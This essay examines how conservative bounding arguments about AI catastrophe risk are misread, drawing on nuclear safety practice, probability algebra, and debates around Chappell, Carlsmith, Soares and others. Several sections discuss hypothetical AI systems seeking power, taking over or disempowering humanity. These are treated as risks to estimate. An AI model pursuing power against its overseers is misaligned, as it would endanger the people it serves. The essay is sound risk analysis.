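# Conservative bounding arguments in AI risk and how audiences misread them

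## Floors, ceilings and best estimates

In a conservative bounding argument, a speaker grants an opponent's assumptions and shows that a worrying conclusion follows anyway. Such arguments are common in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a researcher thinks advanced AI has about a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe, and is talking to a skeptic who would say one in fifty. The researcher says that even if the chance is as small as the skeptic thinks, people should act, because so much is at stake. Later the skeptic tells a friend that the researcher thinks the chance is small.

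The numbers are only for illustration, but people do talk this way. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, discussed the habit in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). In the comments under his essay, he listed a near copy of the researcher's sentence among things to avoid saying if the speaker believes the danger is substantial. One commenter wrote that many replies to blog posts critical of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and people into AI safety, took the movement to be worried about a low probability of a very bad outcome. Another had seen the same thing on a technology forum, but suspected that the people writing it mostly wanted to attack the movement. These anecdotes don't establish that readers picked up the idea from arguments like the researcher's, and some readers may have picked it up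 from people who do think the probability is low.

In the opening conversation, the skeptic's one in fifty is a *granted premise*, an opponent's assumption that a speaker accepts for the sake of argument. The researcher uses it to argue for a *floor*, a value that the true risk equals or exceeds. Whether the floor holds depends on whether the skeptic's assumptions really do understate the danger. A *ceiling* is a value that someone argues the true quantity does not exceed. Phrases like "at least 10%" and "up to 10%" are *single-bound statements* because they give only one end of a range.

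The researcher's own *best estimate*, the value an analyst gives when trying to err in neither direction, was one in three, but it never came up in the conversation. The skeptic inferred an *expected case*, which is what an audience takes a speaker to think will happen, as opposed to the least or the most that could. The researcher's best estimate was about seventeen times the expected case the skeptic inferred.

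The researcher's reasoning also needs a *decision threshold*, the level above which a risk justifies a given action. If any chance of catastrophe above 1 per cent justifies mandatory safety testing, then the skeptic's 2 per cent exceeds the threshold, and the two can agree on testing while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, was talking about a threshold when he said that extinction is so bad that even a 1 per cent chance of it is unacceptable (reported in Fortune, 2025). He didn't give his own estimate of the chance in that remark, though a reader could easily conclude that it was about 1 per cent.

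The consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives two thresholds for the yearly risk that a nuclear accident kills a particular person. ONR regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and its inspectors stop looking for improvements when the risk is below 1 in a million. The thresholds have no legal force; inspectors use them to decide where to focus. ONR asks for realistic or best-estimate figures when comparing a risk with these thresholds, on the grounds that the framework behind them drew on actual industrial data.

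Arguments about AI often take the form of a floor because speakers and skeptics disagree about premises that nobody can test yet, such as how soon AI will surpass people or whether anyone will be able to control it. A speaker who can't settle such a premise can still grant it and argue about what follows. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, deliberately assumes only "at least a 1% chance" that artificial superintelligence arrives within five years. A commenter still objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so a reasonable starting point gives each decade a very small probability.

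### Which number is the best estimate?

ONR's *Glossary of terms* describes a best-estimate analysis as the most accurate one that the model and the analysts' knowledge allow, with no deliberate bias. This description doesn't specify which number to use. UK nuclear operators wrote the Safety Case Forum's guide *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) for people who prepare safety cases, the documented arguments that a plant is safe to run. The guide acknowledges that "best estimate" could mean any of three averages: the mean (the sum of the values divided by how many there are), the median (the value with half the values above it and half below) or the mode (the most frequent value).

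When values spread evenly around a middle, the three coincide and nobody has to care. Radiation doses don't usually behave like that. Take ten equally likely doses that a worker might receive in some accident, in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose:

2, 2, 2, 3, 6, 6, 10, 19, 40, 60

The mode is 2 mSv and the median is 6 mSv. The ten values add up to 150 mSv, so the mean is 15 mSv. An analyst could report any of the three as the best estimate without adding a safety margin, and the highest is more than seven times the lowest.

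The Safety Case Forum prefers the mean because it rises when the uncertain upper end of the range stretches, whereas the mode can be far too optimistic. If the 60 in the list were 600, the mean would rise from 15 to 69, while the mode and median would stay the same. But the Forum also warns that an analyst who simply uses the average may present a threshold as not exceeded when there is a significant chance that it is. It gives 20 mSv to a worker as an example of a threshold for design basis analysis, the part of a safety case in which analysts have to make cautious assumptions. All three averages in the original list are below 20, yet two of the ten outcomes are above it.

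Real data can be more lopsided than the made-up list. For 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, the Forum gives a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq, a measure of radioactivity), a 90th centile of 2.0 GBq and a maximum so far of 29 GBq, about a hundred times the mean. It doesn't give the median, but most consignments must be well under the mean. A tenth of them hold at least 2.0 GBq each, which contributes at least 0.2 GBq to the mean of 0.3, so the other nine tenths can average at most about 0.11 GBq.

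Other fields have also had trouble with the words they use for estimates. Rose (2001), in *A Case Against 'Most Likely'*, reported asking classes of oil geologists what "most likely" meant and having them mark the most likely values on an example prospect. Their choices ranged from values with a 90 per cent chance of being exceeded to values with only a 20 per cent chance. A few geologists cynically suggested that the term meant whatever outcome would sell the prospect. Rose wanted the industry to drop it.

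The word "expected" is worse because it has both a technical and an everyday meaning. In statistics, an expected value is a mean. When the White House budget office drafted a bulletin that treated "central" and "expected" estimates as the same thing, the National Research Council's *Standards for Risk Assessment* (2007) called that misleading and asked for precise language. "Expected case", as used here, has a third meaning, which is a belief about what a speaker believes. With a yes-or-no event, the everyday word can mislead even when everyone is honest. Someone who gives catastrophe a one in three chance thinks it is more likely not to happen, so they can truthfully answer no when asked "do you expect a catastrophe?" The listener may then infer a probability far below one in three.

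A published estimate may also include other people's views. TechSpot quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, as putting the chance that AI systems "will take over" at 10 to 20 per cent, which he called a wild guess. But *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Soares's book, quotes Hinton from 2024 as personally putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. Hinton has explained that the lower range takes account of the opinions of people he knows who think the risk is smaller. The 10 to 20 per cent range is therefore closer to a pooled estimate than to his own best estimate, and it isn't a floor. Readers who see only the number can't tell this.

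### Caution in two directions

A *conservative assumption* is one chosen because it errs in a known direction. Safety engineers and advocates use "conservative" for errors in opposite directions.

A safety engineer errs towards overestimating harm. A National Academies text on risk assessment describes conservatism as deliberately choosing an estimate that the assessor thinks is more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it. The Safety Case Forum gives the example of a worker's dose in an accident, where the conservative figure might be 60 mSv and the best estimate 15 mSv. The Forum gives only these two figures; the ten doses above have a mean of 15 and a maximum of 60 to match them. The larger figure serves as a ceiling, and if even that is tolerable, the plant is safe enough and nobody needs to work out the real dose. The analyst's choice of figure matters here because the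 two fall on either side of the 20 mSv threshold.

A ceiling of this kind needn't be absolute. The Forum accepts that an analyst may take the 90th centile of the waste data as a conservative value, knowing that one consignment in ten will be higher. A conservative figure also doesn't always come with a best estimate. Under ONR's definition, the result only has to bound the best estimate on the safe side "where known", and often nobody has calculated one.

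A ceiling can be good enough to support a safety rule and still be a poor forecast, as with the transport of spent nuclear fuel in the United States. Ammerman, Weiner and colleagues (2013) explain in *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* that the first official assessment, in 1977, deliberately used conservative values because it had little data. The regulator concluded that its rules were adequate even on those assumptions. For the accident with the largest release, the 1977 assessment gave a collective dose (the doses of everyone exposed, added together) of 110 person-sieverts. A study in 2000 gave 9,000. Ammerman and colleagues, with better models and data on the fuel actually being shipped, got 2.18, about a fiftieth of the 1977 figure.

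People do mistake ceilings for forecasts, and sometimes design equipment around them. The Safety Case Forum describes a plant where analysts had overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp. The plant installed an interlock to keep people out of the area while fuel was there. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened, because the fuel gave off too little radiation to trip the interlock. According to *What does it mean when the risk assessment says 4.73 x 10⁻⁵?* (2014), the US Environmental Protection Agency has cautioned that its own high-end risk estimates are not "necessarily a realistic prediction of risk" and that the true value may be as low as zero.

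It is unclear whether such warnings help. NASA declined to adopt numerical safety goals after 1969, and people at the time explained that managers treat numbers as absolute judgments whatever warnings come with them. The National Research Council, which reports this, adds that early estimates of catastrophic failure were so high that publishing them would have endangered the space programme, so the explanation about managers may have been an excuse.

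An advocate facing skeptics errs the other way. The researcher in the opening example uses only what the skeptic already accepts, leaving out most of the researcher's own reasons for thinking AI dangerous, and gets a floor on the risk. If even the floor is above the decision threshold, there is reason to act. The researcher would call this a conservative estimate, which is fair in ordinary English, but a nuclear engineer would call it the opposite. The Safety Case Forum uses "an optimism" for an approach that would put the result on the unsafe side of the best estimate. By that definition, the skeptic's one in fifty is an optimism if the researcher is right about AI. An engineer who hears "conservatively, 2 per cent" might even assume that the real figure is lower, mistaking a floor for a ceiling.

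Listeners can mistake either kind of cautious bound for the expected case, but the resulting errors go in opposite directions. Someone who takes 60 mSv as the forecast thinks the accident is four times as harmful as the analyst does. Taking one in fifty as the researcher's forecast leads a listener to underestimate the danger and think the researcher is barely worried.

The Safety Case Forum suggests running a best-estimate analysis alongside the conservative one, so that readers can see how much caution the conservative one contains. After years of conservative rules, reactor regulators came to accept a method that goes further, called *best estimate plus uncertainty*, in which analysts use realistic models throughout and state the error range separately. Soares gives AI advocates less technical advice, and one of his examples of what to say, for a speaker who believes it, begins "I'm not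 talking about a tiny risk."

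## How granting a skeptic's premise sets a floor

Suppose a skeptic thinks AI progress will be slow, and a speaker answers that even with slow progress the chance of a disaster is 3 per cent. That figure is a floor on the overall chance of disaster only if faster progress would be at least as dangerous, which neither of them has mentioned.

Let D be the disaster and S the skeptic's premise. Write P(D|S) for the probability of the disaster if S is true, and P(D|not S) for its probability if S is false. S must be one or the other, so the total probability of the disaster is an average of the two, weighted by how likely S is:

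P(D) = P(D|S)P(S) + P(D|not S)P(not S)

Neither term can be negative, so dropping the second one leaves a number that P(D) must equal or exceed:

P(D) ≥ P(D|S)P(S)

This is a *discounted floor*, because it discounts the risk by the chance that the skeptic is right. It always holds. But people hardly ever discount in conversation. They say "even if progress is slow, it's 3 per cent" and treat P(D|S) by itself as the least the risk could be. To see when that works, subtract P(D|S) from both sides of the first formula:

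P(D) − P(D|S) = P(not S) × [P(D|not S) − P(D|S)]

Unless S is certain, the right-hand side is negative whenever P(D|not S) is less than P(D|S). So the *undiscounted floor*, P(D|S), holds only if the disaster is at least as likely when the skeptic is wrong as when the skeptic is right.

A speaker might think the skeptic's premise is 60 per cent likely to be true, and put the risk at 3 per cent if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. The discounted floor is 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 per cent, and the undiscounted floor is 3 per cent. The speaker's full estimate is 9.8 per cent, because it adds 0.4 × 20, or 8 points, to the 1.8. The two floors are valid lower bounds, but they are far below the speaker's full estimate.

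If the risk is only 1 per cent when the premise is false, the full estimate falls to 1.8 + 0.4, or 2.2 per cent. The discounted floor still holds, but a speaker who says "at least 3 per cent" overstates the risk.

The discounted floor shrinks as the speaker's doubts about the skeptic's premise grow, so it is almost useless to speakers who strongly disagree with the skeptic. If the speaker gives the premise a 10 per cent chance instead of 60, and the risks are still 3 and 20 per cent, the discounted floor drops to 0.3 per cent while the full estimate rises to 18.3 per cent.

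A better bound also counts the case where the skeptic is wrong. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, did this with a premise he called the Moral Realism Tall Order. Roughly, it is the hope that there are moral truths, that a superintelligent AI would discover and obey them, and that this would turn out well for humans. He gave the premise a probability strictly between zero and one. Even if its truth would remove the danger completely, the chance that it is false keeps the total risk above zero. He was wary of stating that result alone, since people tend to hear "nonzero" as "very small", and his own estimate of the risk over the next hundred years was around 10 per cent.

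### "For the sake of argument" and *a fortiori*

A lawyer who says "even if my client signed the letter, it wasn't a contract" is assuming the signature for the sake of argument. She makes no claim about what follows if he didn't sign. A speaker can likewise grant S for the sake of argument, work out P(D|S), and stop. That is enough for a skeptic who is certain of S, because to that skeptic the risk is P(D|S).

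Arguing *a fortiori* (Latin for "from the stronger") requires one more claim, that the conclusion is at least as likely if the premise is false. In the notation above, this means P(D|not S) ≥ P(D|S). Both kinds of argument usually begin with "even if", so listeners often can't tell which one a speaker is making, and I suspect many speakers haven't decided which one they mean.

The *a fortiori* method was part of military planning in the 1950s. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, a RAND Corporation memorandum based on a course for the US Air Force, Kahn and Mann (1957) advised analysts to "bend over backwards" to hurt their own proposal and help its rivals. If the proposal still came out ahead, they would be in a superb position to recommend it.

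In one of their examples, an imaginary air force has $60 million to protect its planes. The analysts want to spend it on sheltered airfields, and a rival prefers area defence. The rival thinks area defence is 10 per cent more effective, and shelters 10 per cent less effective, than the analysts do. On the rival's assumptions, area defence does about 7 per cent better against a light attack. Against a heavy attack, it saves only 7 per cent of the force, while shelters save 21 per cent.

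The analysts only have to persuade the rival that he shouldn't assume a heavy attack won't happen. They don't have to persuade him that one is probable. Kahn and Mann called it "perfectly legitimate to talk this way" even if the analysts do think a heavy attack is probable. The logic seems right, but a rival who heard only this argument could easily conclude that the analysts considered a heavy attack improbable.

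Kahn and Mann wanted most studies to have two stages, one to find out what to recommend and another to produce evidence that would convince a hostile but intelligent audience. The analysts' own assumptions matter most in the first stage, but the audience may see only the second.

Sometimes the analyst concedes so much that the rival's plan wins. Kahn and Mann recommended a break-even analysis for these cases, in which the analyst finds the assumptions that would make the two options equal and asks the audience whether they are reasonable. The same method works for AI. Suppose an action is justified above a 5 per cent risk, and both sides accept a 60 per cent chance of slow progress and a 3 per cent risk if it is slow. Slow progress then contributes 1.8 points (0.6 × 3), and the total reaches 5 per cent if the risk without slow progress is 8 per cent (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). The skeptic has to judge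 whether the risk without slow progress is above or below 8 per cent, and doesn't have to guess what the speaker privately believes.

### Does the concession lower every route to harm?

A speaker who grants a skeptic's premise usually assumes that it makes the world safer. One way to check is to list the routes to disaster and ask how the premise affects each. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) lists five routes by which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. In one, nobody intends the deaths, and in the other four, a state, some other institution, an individual or the AI itself intends to kill.

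Slow progress gives people more time to test systems and write laws, but it also gives them time to get complacent and gives the technology time to spread. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist interviewed by Gilson (2026), observed that nobody pushed the red button during the Cold War, and asked whether anyone could ensure the same if eight billion people had access to it. If slow progress means many more people get dangerous tools before good defences exist, the individual route becomes more likely.

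Some work in economics also suggests that going faster may be safer. Jones (2025) explains in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that Aschenbrenner and Trammell think humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. Speeding up growth might then be the best way to get through it. If that applies to AI, a speaker who grants slow progress may have granted the more dangerous case, in which case P(D|S) isn't a floor.

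Granting that AI will reach only human-level ability rules out a vastly smarter machine outmanoeuvring everyone, but it leaves other dangers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI needn't be human-level, general or superintelligent to threaten humanity's existence. Jones's example of misuse is a data centre full of AI biochemists of Nobel calibre, which could invent a virus ten times deadlier and more virulent than smallpox.

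The concession also has a drawback. *ARCHES* points out that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes, and a limit on AI's ability would also limit that help. I doubt this outweighs the benefit for anyone who is mainly worried about superintelligence, but the speaker should at least consider it.

Granting that AI will have no goals of its own rules out the route that depends on the AI's intent but leaves the other four open. It might even make some of them more likely, because a tool that never refuses is useful to a murderer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes experts as divided between those who see AI as a controllable tool and give low probabilities of doom, and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. This is consistent with the idea that granting "it's only a tool" lowers the total probability, but it isn't proof,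 because these are the opinions of different people and the condition is about what one person should believe in each case.

Granting a skeptic's premise can raise the risk from one route and still give a valid floor. Suppose that AI without goals carries a 3 per cent risk, all from human misuse. If AI has goals, the misuse risk falls to 1 per cent because the AI sometimes refuses, but a 6 per cent risk of AI takeover brings the total to 7 per cent. The 3 per cent is then a valid floor, even though granting that AI lacks goals tripled the misuse risk. If the takeover risk were 1 per cent, the total with goals would be 2 per cent and the floor would fail. Checking whether the premise raises the risk from any route is a quick way to find possible problems, but a speaker who finds one still has to estimate how much each route changes.

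Granting some premises sounds like a concession but hardly lowers the estimated risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs an argument that AI is an existential risk only because of human frailty, so people can reduce the risk by working on that frailty and have little need to spend much on superintelligence scenarios. Because humans are quite frail, a speaker can grant that the risk depends on human frailty without conceding much.

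If S is "AI will reach human level and stop there", S is false if AI goes on to superintelligence, but also if AI never reaches human level, which is easy to forget. Someone who expects AI to stall well below human ability thinks that if S is false, the outcome will probably be fairly safe. For that person, "even if AI only reaches human level" isn't a cautious assumption.

### Whether to act, and how much to do

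With a decision threshold of 1 per cent, people can act without settling who is right about S, because all three figures from the first worked example (1.8, 3 and 9.8 per cent) are above the threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent, only the full estimate justifies acting. Someone who knows only that the risk is at least 3 per cent can't tell whether it is above 5, so a floor below the threshold isn't evidence against acting.

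Even a floor above the threshold may say little about how much to do. Jones built a model of how much of its income a society should spend each year, for about a decade, to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI. His baseline values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending depends heavily on the risk:

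| Extinction risk with no spending | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

Suppose a speaker's best estimate of the risk is 2 per cent, but they argue from a floor of 0.5 per cent to persuade a skeptic. The two can agree that the world should spend a lot more than it does. But if the skeptic then plans with 0.5 per cent, the budget will be about a third of what the speaker's estimate would justify.

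By Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when the product of the effectiveness of spending and the value of the lives at stake is below 1. The product is 3 when the risk is 1 per cent, and it rises in proportion to the risk, so the break-even risk is about a third of 1 per cent. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product at a 1 per cent risk would be 0.6, and no spending would be justified. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other inputs, and in about a third of them the best amount to spend was zero.

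All of this assumes that a higher risk gives people more reason to act. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that for one important argument, which holds that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because of how long and how good the future could be. Across a range of assumptions, he finds that pessimism about the risk lowers the value of reducing it. If humanity is going to face large risks century after century, surviving this one adds less to its expected future. A floor doesn't rule out very high risks, so a speaker who relies on the value of the far future can't assume that the case for acting always gets stronger as the risk rises above the floor. This objection applies much less to Jones's baseline, which counts only people alive today.

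### Chappell's minimal argument

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell posted *The basic argument for AI safety* in January 2026. He had seen other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, and couldn't tell whether they thought the risk was negligible or thought people should ignore it anyway. So he wrote what he called an "ultra-minimal" argument and asked those who disagreed which premise they rejected. In paraphrase, it goes:

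1. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a matter of time. Nothing rules it out in principle, and people shouldn't expect society or politics to stop it by default. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that it comes within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
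3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, there is a serious danger of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them.
4. People shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving is enough to count.

He concluded that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. In a footnote, he says he is addressing only people who say AI safety isn't worth discussing at all, and he leaves for later what form the response should take.

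Chappell lets a skeptic be up to 99 per cent confident that ASI won't arrive within five years, and premise 3 also addresses skeptics who don't believe in sudden jumps. He doesn't give his own best estimate for ASI or a catastrophe.

The 1 per cent is a floor on the chance that ASI arrives. Readers can easily mistake it for a floor on the chance of catastrophe, which also depends on how likely disaster is if ASI does arrive. If that chance were one in ten, the floor on catastrophe would be 0.1 per cent, and multiplying cautious figures soon gives a floor far below what anyone believes. In Jones's baseline, a 0.1 per cent risk justifies no spending. That comparison is a bit unfair to Chappell, because it leaves out ASI that arrives after the fifth year and the value of future generations. Premise 4 avoids the multiplication by applying the threshold to the technology itself, so a 1 per cent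 chance of something humanity might not survive is enough. A skeptic who thinks humanity would very probably survive ASI has good reason to question that step.

Some minimal arguments don't use numbers. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* assumes only that AI will change life dramatically and fast, and that such change is hard to steer. It concludes that a terrible result is possible, and calls talk of precise probabilities distracting. This argument is harder to attack than Chappell's, but "possible" only means "above zero", so it can't establish whether the risk exceeds 1 per cent or any other positive threshold.

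*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is critical of premise 3. It argues that the convincing versions of this danger either depend on AI being misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't want) or end with power concentrated among a few people. If so, premise 3 still works against a skeptic whose only claim is that progress will be slow, but it is weaker against one who also expects AI to be aligned and power to stay widely shared.

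Most of the replies were about the 1 per cent. A commenter called fergusq, an AI researcher, made the objection about the many possible decades and added that language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as working out what they can't do and learning it efficiently. fergusq also pointed out that people were already excited about thinking machines in the 1840s, when Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, and that the first general-purpose digital computer took another hundred years.

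Chappell replied that ASI is much more likely in a decade when progress has surprised almost everyone and some experts think ASI could be close. He said Lovelace's contemporaries could reasonably have been about 99 per cent sure of hitting an obstacle soon and still have allowed a credible chance of rapid progress. fergusq accepted the point about the 1840s but thought ASI was too extreme a case for the same reasoning to apply.

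I think Chappell has the stronger argument. To reject a 1 per cent floor, fergusq needs to be more than 99 per cent sure that ASI won't happen, not just think it unlikely, and well-informed people disagree on the question. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify the 1 per cent figure. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Going from "we have no idea" to "at least 1 per cent" also takes some evidence, which is why Chappell brought up recent progress and expert opinion.

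David Mathers, another commenter, tried to get a number from very general considerations. He started with a 25 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) within a hundred years, or 2.5 per cent per decade if spread evenly. He cut that by a factor of five for the coming decade, to 0.5 per cent, and still thought it worth worrying about. His figure is half of Chappell's, for a period twice as long. Mathers also strongly agreed that AGI probably wouldn't arrive within ten years, so readers who thought he considered it unlikely would have been right.

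Yarrow Bouchard objected that nobody can test such numbers. If the next decade goes exactly as someone who gave AGI a 0.002 per cent chance would expect, someone who said 2 per cent, or even 60, can still claim to have been reasonable. That is true, but the 0.002 per cent estimate is just as hard to test. Bouchard also asked whether Chappell's reasoning would require giving Hinduism more than a 1 per cent chance of being correct, since its stakes are also very large. This is close to the objection philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

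Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, and supported some investigation but nothing urgent. If he also accepted a 1 per cent chance of ASI within five years, then to keep his estimate he would have to believe that ASI, if it arrived, had at most a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade. The disagreement would then be mostly about premise 2.

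I find fergusq's objection the hardest to answer, and it would apply even if the 1 per cent figure were correct. Fergusq argued that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that most research on it has no measurable effect on the risk because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. Setting a floor on the risk doesn't answer this objection. In Jones's model, too, a 1 per cent risk justifies no spending if the spending reduces the risk too little. Chappell said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to comment.

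## What happens when cautious assumptions are combined

The effect of one cautious assumption is usually easy to see, but several together are harder to judge because their effects multiply. When radioactive material escapes into the air, the dose to a worker depends partly on how much material there was, what fraction escaped and how much of that the filters removed. The Safety Case Forum imagines an analyst who cautiously uses a value ten times worse than the best estimate for each of these three factors. The assessed dose is then 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 times the best estimate. If the best estimate was 0.1 mSv, the dose in the safety case will be 100 mSv, five times the 20 mSv threshold.

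Much smaller margins also compound quickly. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risks. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and for some estimates it assumed that a person spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. Each choice can look prudent by itself. But if a risk is the product of five independent factors and assessors double each one, their estimate is 32 times too high.

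### How extreme the combined figure is

Suppose an analyst multiplies several independent factors, setting each at its 95th percentile, the value it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The result will be well above the product's own 95th percentile, because the factors are unlikely to all be that high at once. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) gives a way to calculate the effect when the factors are lognormal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed.

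Logarithms help because multiplying factors is the same as adding their logarithms. Let n be the number of factors and σ the standard deviation of each factor's logarithm, a measure of how uncertain the factor is. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Each cautious value is therefore 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale, and n of them add up to 1.645nσ. The standard deviation of the total is only σ√n, because independent errors partly cancel. Dividing one by the other gives the distance of the combined figure above its median, in standard deviations:

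z = 1.645nσ / (σ√n) = 1.645√n

With four factors, z is 3.29, which is about the 99.95th percentile. The analyst meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the dose and ended up with 1 in 2,000.

The σ cancels, so the percentile is the same however uncertain the factors are, but the size of the overestimate depends on that uncertainty. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore used a second measure, the ratio of the combined figure to the value actually at the intended percentile. In the Forum's example, suppose the best estimates are medians and the values ten times worse are 95th percentiles. The combined figure is 1,000 times the median dose, but the true 95th percentile is only about 54 times the median (10 to the power √3), so the ratio is between 18 and 19. If each cautious value were twice the median instead of ten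 times, the ratio would be about 2.4. In five published simulation studies, Cullen found that the compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

Correlation changes the result too. If the factors tend to be high together, their errors cancel less, and the combined figure is less extreme than the formula suggests. When every pair of logarithms has the same correlation ρ, the formula becomes:

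z = 1.645√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For four factors with a correlation of 0.5, the combined figure drops to about the 98th percentile. With a correlation of 1, it is exactly at the 95th, the level of caution the analyst intended. Negative correlation makes the overestimate worse.

People don't seem to have a good feel for how cautious assumptions combine. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, found that the results often drift towards extreme values faster than expert analysts expect.

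### Six small concessions

The same thing happens in reverse when a speaker argues for a lower bound. Suppose a disaster requires six things to be true, and the speaker thinks each is 80 per cent likely if the ones before it are true. The chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. To avoid arguing with a skeptic over every step, the speaker uses 60 per cent for each instead, which reduces the result to 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent.

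Each of those concessions looks small because it lowers the probability of only one premise by a quarter, but together they reduce the estimate by more than four fifths. If the decision threshold is 5 per cent, the speaker's own figures give an estimate well above it, while the floor is just below it.

The condition "if the ones before it are true" matters here. Suppose instead that 80 per cent were the chance of each premise considered alone. The chance of all six being true would still be 26 per cent if they were independent, but it would be 80 per cent if they were either all true or all false. A speaker who ignores such links can end up with a floor much lower than intended. If the premises tend to exclude one another, the true chance could be below 26 per cent, and the supposed floor might not hold.

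Cautious assumptions lower the overall estimate much less when any one of several events would be enough for a disaster. If six independent routes each have a 5 per cent chance, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one happens. Cutting each by a fifth, to 4 per cent, lowers the total to 22 per cent. If a disaster instead requires six premises to hold, cutting each by a fifth, from 80 per cent to 64, lowers the total from 26 per cent to 7. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses a problem with lists of routes, though. Someone who keeps adding routes, and slightly overestimates each, can make almost anything look likely.

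### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's objection

A calculation can come out low even when nobody is trying to be cautious. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. He gave his best guess for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true:

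| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
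| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and called it a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentive to. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He didn't specify in his notes which premises he had revised, but raising the fifth from 40 to 80 per cent would be enough by itself.

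He also tried low and high values for the premises, which gave answers from about 1 to about 40 per cent. When he instead drew values at random from his ranges, the answers spread a little less, as one would expect from the lognormal case, because six low guesses together are more extreme than any one of them.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought the true figure was far higher. He argued that breaking a claim into required steps tends to lower the estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near a half, so n steps give about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's 5 per cent was between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method.

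Soares was applying an argument his colleague Yudkowsky had made in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* about an election forecast. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage, or about 2 per cent overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74 per cent. Yudkowsky argued that people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by then. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should get much higher probabilities.

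That explanation is plausible, but one surprising election is weak evidence that the method usually fails, and the markets also reflected months of other news. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of the method. Kaufman wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. He said his probabilities did account for the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought they were much less likely.

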